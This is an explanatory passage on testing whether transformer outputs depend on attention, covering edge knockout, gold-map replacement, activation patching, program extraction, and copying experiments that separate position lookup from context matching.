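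If a network hasn't learned the task by the time limit, its checkpoints may show why. Rising attention mass is a good reason to continue. If the mass is flat, the experimenter can give the network the correct attention map and train the rest. If it then learns quickly, the obstacle was finding the source tokens. If it still fails, the problem is turning the retrieved information into the right output, and a larger vocabulary may help by making the word matches easier to learn. With a fixed training set, adding strings is also worthwhile, because more steps may not make up for too little data.

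Failed runs alone can't prove that a task is impossible to learn. Even if all 20 runs fail, up to 14% of runs with the same set-up might succeed. One successful run is enough to show that the network can represent the solution, even if that run used easier training data, as with the 60-word vocabulary. Showing that no run could succeed requires a mathematical argument, such as a proof that information from the source token can't reach the output.

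## Testing whether the output depends on the attention

Even a perfect attention map shows only that attention correlates with the output, because a decoder that has memorised the input could attend to the right position and still write the token from memory. Changing an input token doesn't show whether the output depends on the attention either. If a network copies 7 2 9 and we change the 2 to a 5, the second output becomes 5, but any network that copies correctly would do the same, with or without attention. The change only confirms that the output depends on the second input token, which we already know from the network's high accuracy on random strings. To find out whether the token comes through attention or from memory, the experimenter has to leave the input alone and change something inside the network.

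### Three interventions

An edge is the connection from one query position to one position it can attend to. In edge knockout, the experimenter picks an output, looks up its source position in the gold alignment, and sets the attention score of that position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the source gets no weight, and the softmax scales up the other positions' weights proportionally so that they sum to 1. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the experimenter records whether the output changes.

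With scores of 4, 1 and 1, blocking the first edge before the softmax changes the weights from 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Setting the first score to zero would not block the edge, because exp(0) is 1 and the source would keep a weight of 0.16. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would block it, but the remaining weights would sum to only 0.09, so the attention step would return an unusually short vector.

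The usual control is to block randomly chosen edges in the same way. We can work out how much this control proves. If an edge has weight w and leads to the value vector v, and m is the average of the other value vectors under the new weights, then

change in the attention output = w(m − v)

Blocking an edge with weight 0.91 therefore moves the output by 91% of the distance between v and m, while blocking one with weight 0.001 moves it by 0.1% of the corresponding distance. Most random edges have tiny weights, so blocking them will almost certainly look harmless. The control shows that masking an edge doesn't by itself break the network, but not that blocking an equally heavy edge to some other token would be harmless. To test that, the experimenter needs to block heavy edges that don't lead to a source token, for example in other heads.

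In gold-map replacement, the experimenter overwrites the learned weights with a 1 at the correct source position for each output symbol and a 0 everywhere else, keeps the network's own value vectors, and measures accuracy again. In a transformer, the experimenter has to choose which head to replace, and replacing the wrong one can lower accuracy, for instance if the network used that head to count the length of the string. The test also needs a control with a wrong map, such as the gold alignment shifted by one position, because a network whose output doesn't depend on its attention would pass with any map.

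Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one token, say 7 2 9 4 and 7 5 9 4. The experimenter runs the network on the first string and saves its internal vectors. While the network runs on the second string, the experimenter replaces one vector with its saved counterpart and checks whether the second output changes from 5 back to 2. Repeating this for different layers and positions shows where the information about the token is at each stage. The usual measure is

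recovery = (patched − second run) / (first run − second run)

where each term is the output score of 2 minus the output score of 5. A recovery of 1 means that the copied vector was enough to restore the first answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Knockout tests whether an edge is necessary, and gold-map replacement tests whether attending only to the source is enough. Patching tests whether one vector carries enough information to change the answer.

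### A copying example with a backup route

Consider two networks that are copying 7 2 9 4 and have just written the 7. Both give the four input positions the weights 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05, so their attention maps are identical. In both, attention adds 10 times a position's weight to the output score of the digit there. One network has only this attention. The other also remembers the string in its hidden state, which adds 8 to the score of the next digit. A softmax over all ten digits then gives the probability that the network writes 2:

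| Intervention | Attention only | Attention and memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Block the edge to position 2 | 1% | 97% |
| Block the edge to position 1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Put all weight on position 2 (gold alignment) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Put all weight on position 3 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| Run on 7 5 9 4 with the attention output copied from 7 2 9 4 | 99.8% | 62% |

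Knockout distinguishes the two networks, but gold-map replacement doesn't. In the network with memory, blocking the edge has little effect because memory can also supply the token. Removing only the memory would also have little effect, because attention alone gives a probability of 99.8%. The probability falls to 1% only if we remove both. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem for whole attention heads: if two heads do the same job, removing either one makes it look unimportant. A small effect therefore shows that the network can manage without the edge, but it may still use it.

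The row for position 3 shows that the output depends on attention when attention and memory lead to different digits, which never happens in normal use. When all the attention weight moves to the 9, the network with memory outputs 9 with a probability of 88%, even though the next digit stored in its memory is 2.

Large effects can also mislead. After the knockout, the attention step returns an even mixture of 7, 9 and 4, but in training it may always have returned something close to a single token. A real network might make errors on this unfamiliar mixture even if the 2 were available elsewhere. Kadem and Zheng discuss this risk for head removal, where some researchers replace a head's output with its average over many inputs instead of with zero, which is less likely to produce vectors that never occur in normal operation. For copying, redirecting the weight to another position is a good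 check because the attention still lands on one token, as usual, and we can predict the specific mistake. If the network writes 9 after we redirect its attention to the 9, general damage is an unlikely explanation. Patching also uses vectors that the network has computed, though combining them with the rest of another run can still be unnatural.

An experimenter can combine the attention map with the result of the knockout:

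| | Large effect when blocked | Small effect when blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High attention on the source | The output probably depends on this edge. Redirect the weight to rule out general damage. | The token may have a backup route, or its value vector may add little. Block several routes together. |
| Low attention on the source | The value vector may be long enough to make up for the small weight. | The token probably arrives another way, such as through a neighbouring position or another layer. |

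High attention with a small effect does occur in practice. According to Kadem and Zheng, in experiments on the language model BERT, removing some heads with high average attention weights had a negligible effect, while some seemingly minor heads proved critical.

### Blocking the source in bracket sequences

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied knockout and patching to a task with a known source token. The network reads nested brackets of several types, such as ( [ { } ] ), and predicts the next symbol. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so that opening bracket is its source. Unlike in copying, the source position depends on the tokens as well as the length.

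The transformers have two layers with one head each. Sharma and colleagues tested them on pairs of brackets at least 10 positions apart, where the base models were right 98.2% to 100% of the time. They ran the main knockout test on four harder versions, with more bracket types or deeper nesting. The table shows the attention mass in the second layer, and accuracy before and after they blocked the edge to the source in that layer. The last column shows the accuracy of guessing among the bracket types.

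| Bracket types, greatest depth | Attention mass | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 18 | 0.986 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30, 14 | 0.983 | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40, 10 | 0.990 | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40, 18 | 0.983 | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 96.7 points, with a spread of 0.9. This left it almost exactly at the level of guessing, so practically no usable information about the bracket type reached the output any other way.

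Blocking a random edge lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, with a spread of 0.2. Even this drop may come from draws that happened to block the source edge. Equal attention would put between 1.3% and 1.7% on the source, so a random draw over all positions would pick the source about that often, and those draws alone would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points. The control rules out damage from masking itself. But the random edges carried far less weight than the source edge, so the control leaves open whether blocking any edge with a weight of 0.98 would have disrupted the output.

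Sharma and colleagues also looked at depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates a quantity from the hidden states, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When they removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, accuracy on the harder versions didn't fall. The hidden states contain information about depth, but the network seems able to write the right bracket without it.

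They compared the probe's directions with random ones for a related quantity, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. The table shows how many points of accuracy the base model lost when they removed some of the hidden states' 64 directions.

| Directions removed | Found by the probe | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |

Removing random directions did more damage, presumably because they overlapped with information that the output depends on, such as the bracket type. This shows that removing directions from these hidden states can do damage, which makes the zero damage from removing the probe's directions more convincing.

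The probes read the hidden states of the final layer, after the last attention step, so removing directions there could not change where the network had attended. In another test, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, and the attention mass on the source fell by 0.78 with 8 directions and 0.89 with 32. They conclude that these directions help to determine where the second layer attends. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing 8 random directions from the hidden states had already almost halved the accuracy, so some of the drop may be general damage. The safest reading is that the network doesn't need this information in its final hidden states but may well use it earlier to find the source.

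For activation patching, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket and copied vectors from the original run into the changed run. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, recovery was 0 at every stage before the second layer's attention and 1 at every stage after it. As they acknowledge in an appendix, the 1s were inevitable, because they copied the complete vector at that position and nothing else can reach it after the last attention step, so the network had to repeat its original answer. The zeros are the real finding, because they show that the bracket type had not reached that position before the second layer.

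Not every network solved the task this way. One of the additional training runs reached similar accuracy but did the matching in the first layer, which fits theoretical results that bracket tasks have many solutions. Networks also differed in a simple language task, which required matching a verb to a singular or plural subject with up to three distracting nouns in between. Blocking the edge from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked the edge in both layers. If they had tested only the second layer, they could have wrongly concluded that this network didn't depend on attention to the subject.

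### Turning a trained transformer into a program

Knockout tests one edge at a time and doesn't explain how the network found the source. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the whole procedure. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations select positions and average what is there, and others process each position separately.

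The method first rewrites the transformer as a program with one variable for every path that information can take through the heads and layers. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. The program for finding the most frequent character in a string had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one.

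The next step prunes the program by replacing some inputs to operations with constants, which can't carry any information about the string. An algorithm learns which inputs to replace and which constants do the least harm, so this pruning is less likely than zeroing to cause errors through unnatural activations. Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining learned matrices with ready-made rules, such as "select positions with the same token as the current one".

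At each stage, Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of strings for which the program and the original model choose the same token at every output position. They count a program as successful if it matches on at least 90% of strings, and the successful programs averaged 95% after the last stage. The strings are up to 150 tokens long, although the model was trained only on strings of up to 50.

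For copying strings of unique tokens, the program has two attention steps. With the input 7 2 9, it works as follows:

1. Every position attends to the position before it and stores the token it finds there. The position of the 2 now also holds a 7, and the position of the 9 also holds a 2.
2. The current position looks for a position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieves the token there. After writing 2, the program finds the position of the 9, which has stored a 2, and writes 9.

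Special rules for the separator make the program start with the 7, and a constant preference for the end marker makes it output that marker when no other token has a high score. The reversal program instead finds the current token in the input and retrieves the token before it. Both programs passed the 90% threshold and use context matching, which a perfect attention map could not have shown.

High match accuracy alone would be weak evidence. If a model copies nearly every string correctly, any correct copying program will match it, including one that uses position lookup. The result is persuasive because Huang and colleagues obtained the program by pruning the model itself, and the remaining parts were sufficient to reproduce its output. But the pruning could have removed a backup route that the full model uses.

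The method worked mainly on models that generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues found at least one such model for eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks and could extract a program from it. The method failed for models that solved only the training lengths. One reversal model got all strings up to length 50 right, 40.7% of those at lengths 51 to 100, and none beyond that. The method also failed on a copying model near the end of its training, which got 99.9%, 99.2% and 81.0% right in the same three ranges. It succeeded on the finished model, which got 99.1% of the longest strings right.

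Length generalisation and successful extraction don't always go together, however. In the main comparison for formal languages, which include bracket sequences, 14 models generalised, and the method extracted programs from only 9 of them. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per algorithmic task with different random seeds:

| Task | Generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
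| Copying unique tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Reversing unique tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Copying strings with unique pairs of neighbours | 10 | 7 |

The pruning may have failed partly because a program also had to reproduce the model's sometimes erratic mistakes on long strings. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated it for six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths and poor on the longest strings, this time using only strings of up to 50 tokens. This worked for three of them. It still failed for the other three, although their answers at these lengths were almost always right. These three may work in a more complicated way, but the method also fails when a linear operation can't replace layer normalisation, so a failure doesn't prove that a model has no simple procedure.

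### The same tests in language models

Ordinary text has no gold alignment, but an experimenter can replace a language model's attention map with one computed by a known rule. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 each head's strongest attention weights on simple stories and had it write a Python program that computes the whole map from the text. To score a program, they compared its map with the real one at each pair of positions, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. The best programs averaged 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3B. Since every row of weights sums to 1, a score of 0.79 means that the two maps share about 88% of their weight.

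They then replaced the learned weights with the programs' weights, starting with the heads that had the best fit. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. With programs of the wrong type, such as a grammatical rule in a head that mostly attends to the first token, replacing only 5–10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. So the models were sensitive to the weights in these heads, but weights from a simple rule could work well enough.

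Wrong programs did more harm than removing the heads, which suggests that they fed misleading information into later layers. Removal is therefore the fairer test of whether a head was doing anything useful. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs always raised perplexity less than removal did. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed. Hayes and colleagues think most of the heads they replaced first were attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little. On question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about equally well whether its heads were replaced or removed, until about half were affected. A model's ability to work with a written map is good evidence for that map only if the model does worse without the head.

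Dangal and Shakya, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, kept the heads in place and shifted their attention by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every layer and head. A constant of 2 multiplies each of these tokens' weights by about 7.4 relative to the other tokens. Mean attention to them rose by 16–24%, but the absolute change was small, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B. They measured this rise only for tokens five positions back.

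GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but it was tested with only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that mean attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it.

The experiment is too weak for such a general conclusion. The results are changes in "degradation", which the paper formally defines only as a decline in attention weights over distance, so it isn't clear how far they measure the models' predictions. The paper also has a clearly defined behavioural test, in which a model has to rank the right name above three others, but uses it to compare different models without shifting their attention.

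Even with a better measure, adding attention can't show whether a model needs the attention it already has. In the copying example, moving all the weight to the source raises the probability of the right digit only from 99.8% to just over 99.9%, while blocking the source reduces it to 1%. Spiegel and colleagues also raised the attention on tokens known to be the source, whereas there is no reason to expect the next word to depend mainly on the nearby articles and commas.

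## Testing with longer inputs and repeated tokens

A network can copy a random string by position lookup, which finds each source token by its place in the input, or by context matching, which finds the tokens just written and copies what follows them. Both methods can copy perfectly and produce the same attention map, so telling them apart requires strings on which only one method fails. Repeated stretches cause errors in context matching, while position lookup is more likely to fail at lengths the network never saw in training.

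### How a repeated stretch misleads context matching

Suppose a network copies 7 2 9 7 2 4 by comparing the last two tokens it has written with the input.

| Next output | Last two tokens written | Where they occur in the input | Token that follows | Correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 2 | positions 1–2 and 4–5 | 9 or 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 9 | positions 2–3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 7 | positions 3–4 | 2 | 2 |
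| 6 | 7 2 | positions 1–2 and 4–5 | 9 or 4 | 4 |

If the network always takes the earlier match, it keeps repeating 7 2 9. If it always takes the later match, it writes 7 2 4 and stops. If it weights both matches equally, the source token gets an attention weight of only 0.5. Position lookup avoids the problem because the third output comes from position 3 whatever tokens surround it.

Comparing three tokens would be enough here, since only the second 7 2 comes after a 9. How much context a network needs in general depends on how varied the strings are. If two symbols have probabilities p and 1 − p, two places in a string hold the same symbol with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree on k symbols in a row with roughly the k-th power of that. In a string of 100 tokens there are 99 other places, so the expected number of false matches is about

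99 × (p² + (1 − p)²)ᵏ

The table shows how many tokens the network has to compare to keep this below 0.01.

| Symbols | Chance that two places agree | Tokens to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, equally common | 0.001 | 2 |
| Two, 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 14 |
| Two, 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 17 |
| Two, 85% and 15% | 0.745 | 32 |
| Two, 95% and 5% | 0.905 | 93 |

The last three figures are somewhat too low, because overlapping stretches agree more often than the formula assumes. With 1,000 symbols, context matching is nearly as reliable as position lookup, so a test on ordinary random strings can't show which one the network uses. When 95% of the tokens are the same, the network would have to compare nearly the whole string to match by context.

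### Copying strings of two symbols

For *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, a team at Tsinghua University used strings of two symbols to test whether transformers copy with a mixture of both methods. The team generated three kinds of string, including uniform strings, in which both symbols are equally likely, and imbalanced strings. For each imbalanced string, the team first picked the probability of one symbol from seven values between 0.05 and 0.95, then drew the tokens independently.

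Recursive-flip strings start with a single random token. The generator then repeatedly writes the string twice with a new random token in between. Starting from 0 and inserting 1, 0 and 1 gives 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. In the last string, the fourth, eighth and twelfth tokens all follow 010, but they are 0, 1 and 0 respectively. In a string of 4,095 tokens, every 128th token follows the same 127 tokens, yet it can be either symbol. A network that compares 127 tokens or fewer cannot tell these positions apart.

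The team trained one-layer and 12-layer transformers on strings of 1 to 100 tokens, using four common position encodings. After training on uniform strings, the transformers copied new uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced ones. We would expect this from context matching, which needs to compare only about 14 tokens in uniform strings. After enough training on imbalanced strings, the transformers copied all three types of string almost perfectly at the training lengths, but they did not generalise to longer strings with any of the four encodings.

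These results presumably describe the 12-layer networks, because the team also proved that one layer isn't enough. The proof covers every position encoding that is shift-invariant, which means that the score between two positions depends on their tokens and the distance between them but not on where they are in the sequence. RoPE (rotary position embedding), which most current language models use, is shift-invariant. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the product of a query at position i and a key at position j depends on their positions only through i − j.

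No one-layer transformer with such an encoding can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. The proof is by contradiction and relies on the fact that one layer can't adjust how far back it looks to the string's length. With one separator, a network has to look three positions back to copy three tokens and five positions back to copy five. The distance to the start of the input indicates the length, but a single layer can't use it to choose between these positions, because the score of each token depends only on that token, the query's own token and the distance between them. The start marker can take weight away from all the other tokens, but it can't make the network prefer the token five positions back to the one three back.

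A second layer removes this obstacle. Attention in the first layer can record each position's distance from a fixed marker, and the second layer can match these distances between input and output. The team proved that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy all strings up to a certain length, which grows almost with the square of the limit on the network's weights. Transformers with two or more layers can therefore represent position lookup, and when they fail to copy, the reason may be the solution that training finds.

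### Attention in a failed copy

The Tsinghua team trained a small RoPE transformer, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, on imbalanced strings of up to 100 tokens. They then examined its attention maps on a 100-token string that it copied incorrectly. The second-layer head, which has to match each output to its source token, attended to the correct diagonal but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby.

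In the first layer, some of the attention went to the markers around the input, which could help the network work out its position. Some went to tokens at a fixed distance from the query, as in the first step of context matching. On a string longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became irregular and broke down once the copy passed the training length. The team concludes that the network combines position lookup, which longer inputs disrupt, with context matching, which repeated tokens disrupt.

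This reading is plausible, but it is based on a few maps and no intervention. The position encoding could also explain the regular spacing of the wrong tokens. RoPE's scores are built from rotations, and the fastest of these usually completes a turn about every six positions. A network that used only position lookup could therefore give extra weight to positions at regular distances from the source, whatever tokens they held. To test this, we could change the tokens while keeping the length fixed. If the extra weight stays at the same distances from the source, the position encoding probably causes it, but if it moves to wherever the recent tokens recur, the network is matching context.

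### Results for commercial language models

In June 2026, the team tested five commercial models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models had to copy binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, divided into five length ranges with 50 strings each. One set contained recursive-flip strings. In the other, each symbol was an "a" with 95% probability and a "b" otherwise. A copy counted as correct only if it had no errors.

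All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. But even a model with a token accuracy of 99.98% would get only about 44% of the 4,095-token strings right if its errors were independent, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models fail to track position in long strings.

Another experiment varied repetition while keeping length fixed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus copied strings of 1,000 symbols. The team built each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols and then flipping each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. For blocks of four, flipping 2% of the symbols leaves 92% of the blocks intact, while flipping 25% leaves 32%. Accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed intact, for all three models and all four block lengths.

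The models copied the more repetitive strings, with 2% flips, less accurately than those with 25% flips. If memory were the limit, we would expect the opposite, because the irregularities amount to about 140 bits of information at 2% and about 810 bits at 25%. Context matching explains the result well, because a model that confuses two blocks may skip one, repeat one or replace a flipped symbol with the regular one. Counting these errors separately would test this explanation better than measuring sequence accuracy.

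None of the models copied reliably in a more practical task either, where they had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated physical signals that repeated every 2 to 10 values.

The team turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, so the models may do better when they can check their work. Several of the companies have also released newer models since June, and the results may not hold for those. But a lack of practice with imbalanced strings doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, because Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still failed after the team trained it on them.

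### Placing the text on a grid

If transformers copy badly because the distance between a token and its copy varies with length, an encoding that keeps this distance constant should help. The team developed 2D-RoPE, which gives every token a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. When the input is on one line and the copy on the next, each source token is in the same column as its copy, or a fixed number of columns away if the lines begin with different labels. The network uses half of each query and key for rows and half for columns, so it can find the source by the same shift whatever the input's length.

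The team proved that one layer is now enough. In the construction behind the proof, all tokens have the same query and the same key, so attention depends only on position and the network cannot match context. The value vectors of 0 and 1 point in opposite directions, and all other tokens have a value of zero. The source gets more than half of the attention, so it outweighs everything else combined, and the network copies perfectly even if the source's share is only slightly above 0.5.

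One-layer networks trained on strings of up to 100 tokens copied strings up to 1,000 times as long without errors. Twelve-layer networks copied strings up to 100 times the training length. The team also trained language models with each encoding on ordinary text and then on 200,000 imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of new imbalanced strings that the models copied perfectly.

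| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million parameters, RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million parameters, 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The larger RoPE model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 26.8% when the length doubled. It would have fallen only to about 99.2% if the error rate per token had stayed the same, so the model clearly has a problem with length itself. The 2D-RoPE model had the same training and did far better, which is good evidence that the difficulty lay in locating the source by position. On tests of common-sense reasoning, the two larger models scored about the same (45.9% with RoPE and 46.8% with 2D-RoPE).

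However, the advantage depends on the layout. When the team replaced the line break between input and output with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its ability to generalise to longer strings, but a variant that learns where to start new rows kept it.

The grid should also help less with reversal. In bigram flipping, the source is always one column to the right or left of its position in copying. In reversal, the source of output t is in column n + 1 − t, so the shift between columns depends on both the output step and the string's length. With ordinary positions, the distance in reversal depends only on the output step. An encoding that makes copying easier can therefore make reversal harder, and good results on one task don't show that a network has learned to look up positions in general.

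### What goes wrong on longer inputs

Earlier models that weren't transformers also had difficulty with longer inputs. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, trained LSTM encoder-decoders to reverse binary strings of about 10 tokens and tested them on strings of about 50. The table shows the highest accuracy from ten training runs.

| Network | Training lengths | Longer strings |
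| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM without attention | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 100.0% | 51.7% |

On longer strings, the network with attention did hardly better than guessing, which would get 50% of binary tokens right. The decoder could attend to every input token's hidden state, so a lack of memory can't explain this result. Merrill suggests that training favours strategies that don't extend to longer strings.

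In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) recorded the types of errors transformers made, because accuracy alone doesn't show what a network does wrong. They trained transformers with one layer and one head on strings of a's and b's with lengths in a narrow range, such as 31 to 40. The tasks were copying, reversal and "flip", which here means replacing every a with b and every b with a.

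On strings longer than those in training, almost every output contained an error. In copying and flip, the networks mostly stopped too early, but what they had written was usually correct. In reversal, the output was already wrong before it stopped. On strings shorter than those in training, networks that had learned only copying or only flip were often correct, but reversal never generalised.

The gold alignment may explain this difference. In copying and flip, the source position of each output doesn't depend on the length of the string. A network that has learned to look up positions 1 to 40 can therefore start a copy of 50 tokens correctly. In reversal, the first output comes from the last input position. For a string of 50 tokens that is position 50, which the network never attended to in training. Shorter strings don't help either, because the source position, n + 1 − t, still changes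 with the length.

Zavoral and colleagues also tested whether the networks stopped early only because they had learned where to expect the end marker. They made another version of the tasks that padded every output to 70 tokens with extra symbols, so the end marker always came at the same place. On longer inputs, the networks switched to the extra symbols too early. They seem to have learned how long the copied part should be as well as how to copy it.

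Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, avoided unfamiliar positions in longer inputs. Instead of numbering the input tokens consecutively, they gave them random labels in ascending order, so three tokens might be labeled 4, 19 and 33. The labels ranged up to 50, so a network trained on strings of 5 to 25 tokens had already seen all the labels it would need for strings of 26 to 50.

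The network had to write each token together with its label. It could therefore copy by looking for the next higher label in the input, and reverse by looking for the next lower one. A single layer with one head was enough for either task. This doesn't contradict the proof about one-layer transformers, because the labels are part of the tokens' vectors and the attention scores don't depend on distance alone.

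On the longer strings, the networks predicted 99.03% of token features correctly in copying and 99.75% in reversal. Each token had a shape, a colour and a texture, which were scored separately. The networks also predicted 100.00% of the labels correctly in both tasks. Because no two tokens in a string share a label, this suggests that the networks found the right source almost every time and made their few mistakes when reading out its features. The evidence is weaker for the longest strings, where the labels become predictable. A string of 50 tokens uses every label from 1 to 50, so a network could predict the labels by counting.

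Li and McClelland report results with standard position encodings only for a sorting task, where two-layer networks reached 99.60% with random labels, compared with 57% and 73% with two standard encodings. The random labels probably also helped with copying and reversal, but the sorting results don't show by how much.

### A test set that separates the two methods

A useful test set varies length and repetition independently. Half the strings have lengths from the training range, and the other half are longer, up to twice the training maximum. In each half, some strings have no repeated stretches, and others contain a stretch that occurs twice, followed by a different token each time. The training data should include repeated stretches too. Otherwise, a network may fail on them only because its training didn't require position lookup.

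Each string with a repeat should also have a partner without one. For example, 3 8 5 1 6 3 8 4 contains 3 8 twice, and its partner could be 3 8 5 1 6 9 2 4. If the network writes 4 as the third output for the first string but correctly writes 5 for its partner, the repeated stretch caused the error, because the length and the source position are the same in both.

| Training length, no repeats | Training length, repeats | Longer, no repeats | Longer, repeats | Likely explanation |
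| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Context matching |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Position lookup that works only at the training lengths |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A mixture that needs both methods |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Both methods, each able to replace the other |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Position lookup that generalises, or context matching over longer stretches than the test contains |

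The experimenter can check the last case by varying the length of the repeated stretch, for example from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. A network that compares m tokens can't tell apart two copies of a stretch that is m tokens or longer. If it handles repeats of two tokens but gets only about half of the ambiguous outputs right with repeats of four, it probably compares three or four tokens.

Failures on longer strings are harder to interpret, because context matching can also get worse with length as softmax weights become diluted. The errors themselves then provide more information:

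| Error | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The network writes the token that follows the other copy of the stretch | Context matching |
| It writes a neighbour of the source token | Imprecise position lookup |
| It stops near the longest training length | A learned limit on output length |

If a network stops early, it produces no further outputs to check. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end marker so the network has to continue. The experimenter can also supply the correct earlier outputs and test each later position separately, which keeps one mistake from causing others.

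The attention maps should agree with the errors. If a network matches context, it should put weight on the token after the other copy of the stretch, but not at that position in the partner string. Averaging the maps of many strings of the same length, each with its repeated stretch in a different place, also helps, because weight that depends on position remains visible while weight that follows the repeated stretches spreads out.

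The other two tasks need different strings. In reversal, the network writes the input backwards, so the two copies of a stretch must have different tokens before them, not after them. In bigram flipping, both copies should consist of whole pairs, since a stretch that starts in the middle of a pair would produce a different output. For all three tasks, about 300 strings per group are enough to start, because if a network makes no errors on 300 strings, its true failure rate on such strings is below 1% with 95% confidence.

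## When a model solves the task but its attention misses the source token

Suppose a network copies random strings perfectly but gives the source tokens an average attention weight of only 0.05. The correct copies prove that information about those tokens reached the output, but the attention map doesn't show how. This can happen for several ordinary reasons.

### Information that moved before the attention step

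When a recurrent encoder reads 7 2 9 4, its hidden state at the 9 may still contain the 2. The decoder can then output the 2 by attending to position 3, with almost no weight on position 2. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* describes a recurrent translation model whose attention was off by one word throughout, which would fit this explanation.

Serrano and Smith found signs of the same effect in text classifiers. They set attention weights to zero one by one, starting with the largest and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, until the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder that read the whole text, this often meant removing a large share of the weights. The class changed much sooner with an encoder that combined each word only with its nearest neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. The recurrent encoder had apparently spread the evidence over many hidden states.

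*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that transformers, too, mix information from many input tokens into each hidden state, mostly from nearby ones, though each state keeps some information about its own token. It estimated each token's contribution using gradients, which measure how strongly a hidden state responds to small changes in the token's input vector.

The quickest check is to average the attention weights by their distance from the source token. If most of the weight is one position to the right, the experimenter can shift the gold alignment by one and score the map again. In copying, the same pattern appears if the experimenter has assigned each row of the map to the output before the correct one. In flipping, that error puts the weight alternately one position to the left of the source and three to the right. If the information has instead moved to the next position,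 the weight should stay one position to the right.

To confirm the result by activation patching, the experimenter copies only the hidden state at position 3 from a run on 7 2 9 4 into a run on 7 5 9 4. If the second output token changes from 5 to 2, that state supplied the token.

### Small weights on long value vectors

A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 10 contributes as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. If all the other value vectors have length 1, a source token with weight w contributes more than the other tokens combined when its vector is longer than (1 − w)/w. This threshold is 9 for a weight of 0.1 and 19 for a weight of 0.05.

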